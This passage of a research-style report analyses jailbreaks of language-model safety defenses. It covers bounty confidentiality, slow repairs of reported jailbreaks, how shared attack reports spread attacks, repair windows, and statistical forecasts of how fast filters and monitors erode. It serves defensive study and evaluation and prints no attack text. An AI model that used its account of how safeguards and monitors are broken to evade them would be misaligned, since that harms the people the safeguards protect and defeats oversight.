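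OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and both agreements may prevent researchers from warning other companies with the same weakness. Companies also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. Anthropic's program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement and publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would alert every affected company and publish how long each takes to fix reported jailbreaks.

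Reporting a jailbreak does not guarantee a quick repair. Two companies received a report of the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) at least six weeks before the paper was published. Both reproduced the attack and were still working on mitigations when the paper appeared. The makers of five filters received a report of the attack in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) in October 2026, and none had replied by the time of writing.

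Reports can also spread the attacks they describe. Tensor Trust showed account owners the full text of every attack against them so that they could repair their defenses. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached the player. Players were rewarded for attacking, so a company's security staff would probably behave differently, but the finding still matters for any database of jailbreaks that many people can read. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a report format that describes the technique without giving the full text.

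Repairing a filter can make it block harmless requests. When Ming and colleagues updated Sangfor's filter to catch requests for help with gambling, they tried training it only on new examples that were difficult for the old version. The updated filter wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless requests. Adding back some of the easier examples reduced this to 1.5%. Attackers could also try to plant misleading examples in the traffic used for automatic updates, so Sangfor has staff confirm each threat before an update begins.

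Repairs also don't reach models that people have already downloaded. Gleave said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

### Why Gleave became less pessimistic

Gleave worked on attacks against machine learning systems for a decade and long argued that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders can gain the advantage in one area, which is stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several messages.

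An attacker can fool an image classifier by getting one wrong label, but to get detailed help with a weapon, they need a language model to interpret the request correctly and keep complying for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. Gleave has found that even jailbroken models usually reveal what they are doing in their written reasoning, which a monitor can check. The attacker also has to keep getting past several defenses, including bans and updated filters. In Gleave's experience, experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models.

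He is more pessimistic about requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, especially in cybersecurity, where blocking too much would hurt the people defending computers. He also doubts that current defenses would stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. His view is credible because his organization tests these systems, but it is still an expert's judgment. The leaderboard excluded adaptive searches and did not measure repair, so it can't confirm that defenders have the advantage.

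### Measuring a defense that can reply

To measure how much repair helps, red-teamers could attack a realistic copy of a service for several months while the company's usual staff tried to detect and stop them. The testers would record:

- the time from the first successful attack to its detection, using the attackers' own logs for the starting point
- the time from detection to a working repair
- the share of new variants that the repair stops when attackers are free to probe it
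- the number and seriousness of the harmful answers that attackers obtain in the meantime

As in other tests, they would also need to track refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose attackers find a new break every 30 days. The share of time the defense is open is the average length of each opening divided by 30 days, provided the openings do not overlap. The result depends heavily on detection and on whether repairs hold:

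| What happens after each break | Average days open | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes it 3 days after the first success | 3 | 10% |
| The same, but a third of repairs fail and each new attempt takes 3 more days | 4.5 | 15% |
| Attackers use it privately for 20 days, then the company repairs it in 3 | 23 | 77% |

A defense that is open 10% of the time may be acceptable for nuisance content such as insults or spam, because the service still blocks most of it over the year, but it could be intolerable for instructions that someone needs to obtain only once. With about 12 openings a year, if each carried a 5% chance that a dangerous person used it before it was repaired, the chance of at least one such use would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Halving the repair time would halve the time the defense is open, but it would not help against someone who gets everything they need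 on the first day of an opening.

Repair is more useful when the harm takes longer to carry out. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all of a model's safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because the people misusing the model needed time to complete their projects. A company that responded within a month could therefore repair the safeguards in time, or restrict access if it found no repair. Clymer and colleagues based the three-month figure on invented inputs, and they say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

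## Forecasting how fast a defense erodes

A company that relies on repairing its defense after each break needs some idea of how soon the next break will come. It could forecast the time until the first break, how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) will rise if the defense isn't updated, or how much more effort its next model will take to break. These need separate forecasts. A defense can hold for months and then become nearly useless within a day of someone posting a universal jailbreak. A new model may take ten times as many hours to break as the last one and still be broken in its first week if ten times as many people attack it.

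### Time until the first break

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or attacker effort, that someone breaks a defense that has held so far. If it stays constant at h per attacker-hour, the chance that the defense survives t hours of attack is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

Suppose red-teamers spend 3,000 hours on a defense without breaking it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the break rate h is about 3/3,000, or 0.001 per attacker-hour. Suppose also that after release, attackers spend 10,000 hours a week on the defense, or about 1,430 a day. At the upper bound, the first break would take 1,000 attacker-hours on average, or about 17 hours from release, and the chance of a break on the first day would be 76%. So 3,000 hours of testing, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, can't rule out a break within about a day of release. To be 95% confident that the chance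 of a break in the first week was below 5%, the testers would need about 580,000 hours without a break.

The upper bound is the worst rate that the test leaves plausible, so it is too pessimistic as a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a less pessimistic forecast for software that controls things like aircraft and nuclear plants. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer who starts with no useful information about it. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

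R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it has so far. For the defense with 3,000 clean hours, the formula gives a 68% chance of surviving the first day and a 23% chance of surviving the first week.

A developer may have other grounds for confidence, such as a good record with similar defenses, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence has to be very strong. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of lasting a million hours must more or less have believed the claim before the test. A good record also provides only limited support. If all n earlier products built by the same method met their target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 80% for a developer whose last three defenses held.

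Automated attackers can supply far more hours of testing than people can. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computing also allowed far more testing of ordinary software, and that the main doubts then became whether the test equipment and the check on the results could be trusted. The judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard missed nearly a quarter of successful attacks, so a million automated attempts with no recorded success could partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

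### Why the hazard does not stay constant

Attackers learn about a defense as they work on it. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the four people who got past all eight questions did so on the sixth and seventh days. If attackers had put in equal effort every day and their chance of success had stayed constant, the probability that all four successes would fall in the last two of seven days would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. The prizes that Anthropic announced partway through may also have contributed to the late successes.

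Attackers also share methods, so one person's discovery raises everyone else's chances. A better attack tool can raise the hazard for many defenses. A patch should lower it, but a bad patch can introduce a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. The 3,000 failure-free hours are therefore weaker evidence once the developer changes the defense.

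One simple way to let the hazard change is to write the chance of survival as

S(t) = e^(−ctᵐ)

The hazard is constant if m is 1, rises with effort if m is greater than 1, and falls if m is less than 1. The next table uses the same invented test and the largest value of c that is plausible given its results, assuming that the public continues from where the testers stopped.

| Hazard | m | Chance of a break on the first day |
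|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 48% |
| Constant | 1 | 76% |
| Rising | 2 | 97% |

If a test produces no breaks, the tester cannot tell which row applies, because all three rows fit that result equally well. The tester has to estimate m from defenses that attackers have broken.

### What software security can add

Software developers have decades of records on how failure rates change as people find and fix bugs. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly. A bug that makes a share E of random tests fail will escape t tests with probability e^(−Et), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t tests is E·e^(−Et). This contribution is largest for bugs with E close to 1/t. Testers have already found most of the bugs that are much easier to trigger, and the much rarer ones hardly ever cause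 a failure. As testing continues, rarer and rarer bugs take over as the main cause of failure. Over a wide range of t, the total comes to

failure rate ≈ k/t

where k depends on the program's initial quality and on how much of it the tests cover. To halve the failure rate, the testers have to double the total amount of testing.

If a defense has only one weakness and attackers find it at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the chance that the weakness remains after 1,000 hours of attack and repair is about 0.005%. If the defense has many weaknesses and k is 5, attackers will still be finding one every 200 hours at that point.

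Real programs can improve even more slowly than this. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that was tested for nearly 12 times as long, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time in total, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

The k/t rule assumes that the mix of tests stays the same. Brady and colleagues observe that when one team has nearly stopped finding bugs, a new tester often finds several important ones quite quickly. Similarly, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after the bounty's participants had found none, so a forecast based on the bounty alone would have missed them.

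Security flaws differ from ordinary bugs because people search for them deliberately. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Even so, half of them went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

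Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how the discovery rate changes, and only one both fitted the data and predicted each next report acceptably. In this model, known as Musa's logarithmic model, the rate after t days is

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + ct)

For large t this has the same form as k/t. The estimated rate fell from 0.051 reports a day (one every 20 days) to 0.024 (one every 42 days).

The evidence from other software is mixed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that flaws are discovered at a constant rate over long periods, though Ozment and Schechter argue that the database behind that result did not reliably record when each flaw entered the code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. They found that both became less vulnerable, although newer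 code was not necessarily more secure.

None of this directly measures how hard the flaws were to find. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent, so waning interest could explain part of the decline. OpenBSD also changed slowly, and at least 61% of the code in the last version dated from the start of the study. A filter that a developer keeps and repairs for years might improve in the same way, but an entirely new AI model would bring new weaknesses.

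Discovery rates can also rise at first. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of the releases, the wait for the first publicly reported vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median time to the first was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If the discovery rate were constant, the first wait would be longer only half the time, and the median ratio would be 1. Successive versions share code and flaws, so the 700 releases are weaker evidence than 700 independent ones would be.

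Clark and colleagues attribute this quiet period mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. Consistent with this, 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, so people had missed them at least once before. The ratio was also almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws in old code. They suggest three reasons why the second flaw comes sooner: it may resemble the first, the methods and tools that found the first may make others easier to find, or the first may attract more attackers. All of these could also apply to jailbreaks. A new kind of filter might go unbroken for weeks only because nobody understands it yet, whereas attackers may already know a filter that the developer carried over from an older model.

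### Growth in attack success

Once attackers can break a defense some of the time, a forecast estimates how often they will succeed as they make more attempts or get better tools. Feng and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts applies when the attacker keeps trying the same goals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a model receives many different queries and a few of them are far more dangerous than the rest.

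They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behavior, which may be tiny, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If the extreme values follow a standard statistical theory, the highest score to expect among n queries rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Written as negative powers of ten, these chances have exponents of 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8, shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries.

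The researchers tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still useful to a developer who saw no failures in testing and wants to know whether to expect any after release.

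Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. If attackers switch to a new method, the ten highest scores from the old one are of little use for predicting later results.

Defenses also erode as attackers' tools improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the language model that writes the attacks. They removed the refusal training from 22 models so that the models would cooperate as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four published attack methods. Each method was allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and the researchers kept the best method's ASR for each pair.

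They measured both models' general capability by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], the capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the median relationship across the targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The formula gives a forecast for a frozen target. Suppose the target scores 80% on the exam and attackers move to better and better models:

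| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

The predicted attack success rate rises eightfold even though the target has not changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

This forecast has passed one test, in which a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results on leading closed models that the researchers had left out of the fit. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavier safety training, and the median formula excludes them. Stronger attack methods also shifted the curve and made it steeper, so a new method could suddenly make the predictions too low.

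Panfilov and colleagues also apply the formula to human attackers, whom they assign an exam score of 89.8%. Against a model that scores 95%, the predicted ASR is 11%, and it falls further as models improve. This extension is more speculative because an exam score is a rough stand-in for a person's skill at jailbreaking, and people invent methods that the four automated attacks did not include.

### Effort across successive models

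The UK AI Security Institute has attacked leading models for several years and reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute had still broken every system it had tested.

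Two times are too few to establish a trend. If each is the time of a single break and each model's hazard was constant, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Extending the trend would also give strange results, since a 42-fold rise every six months would bring the time to nearly 300 hours after six months and over 12,000 hours after a year.

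The comparison also mixes different kinds of effort. The 10-minute break used an attack that was already public, so the time does not include the work of inventing it. But Davies says the institute's attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenses improve, so an hour of their work on the second model may have achieved more than an hour on the first. In that case, the rise in time understates how much stronger the defense became. The institute could separate the attackers' improvement from the defense's by having its current team attack the old model again without the public attack.

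An industry average would hide large differences between companies. Davies gives times from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models. A forecast for one company's next model should therefore start from that company's own record and, where possible, from the same kind of harmful request.

Davies disagrees with Panfilov and colleagues about why newer models are harder to break. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate filters and extra training. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues report that a curve based on capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable their targets were, after they excluded the four early Llama models. The contest used human attackers and a different exam, which may account for some of the disagreement.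 The excluded models support Davies's view because they show that safety training can matter more than capability. A company takes a considerable risk if it expects its next model to be safer merely because it is more capable.

### Making a forecast and checking it

A developer could make a forecast from a long red-teaming exercise or bounty in five steps:

1. Record effort as well as successes. The log should show who attacked which version, for how long, with which methods and tools, and how many queries they sent. It should include people who gave up, because leaving out their hours would make the defense look easier to break.
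2. Fit several models to the early attacks only, such as the first third of the hours. These should include a constant hazard, one that falls as k/t and one that rises at first.
3. Use each model to predict the later attacks, and write the predictions down before looking. A prediction might be a 70% chance of at least one new break in the next 500 attacker-hours.
4. Score the predictions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a break occurs, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 40% scores 0.36, and lower is better. One result proves little, so the developer should average over many periods or defenses and check whether the more complicated models beat the constant hazard.
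5. Refit the model when attackers adopt a new method or the developer patches the defense. The old data still shows how long earlier methods took, but it should no longer set the forecast on its own.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend much the same approach for ordinary software, because no single model is reliable everywhere and the accuracy of a model's past predictions is the best guide to whether to trust it. Several models may fit the same early attacks but predict different results for later ones, so a good fit to past data is not enough reason to trust a model.

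New methods are the hardest part of the forecast, but a developer can forecast how often they arrive without knowing what they will be. Sangfor recorded 15 new threats to its filter in three months. If they continued to arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a week without one would be about 32%. The developer can then give one forecast for attacks using known methods and another that allows for new ones.

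None of the studies cited here has validated such a forecast against attackers who kept adapting to a jailbreak defense over weeks or months. Feng and colleagues kept the attack, model and judge fixed and predicted the results of more attempts. Jones and colleagues predicted the results of more queries from the same source, and Panfilov and colleagues predicted how the same four attack methods would perform on new targets.

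Organizers of past contests may already have the data for a first test. One Gray Swan contest, for example, drew millions of attempts from thousands of people. If the logs record the time of each attempt, the organizers could fit the forecasting models to the first few days, predict how many new breaks attackers would find in each target model during the rest of the contest, and publish the errors.
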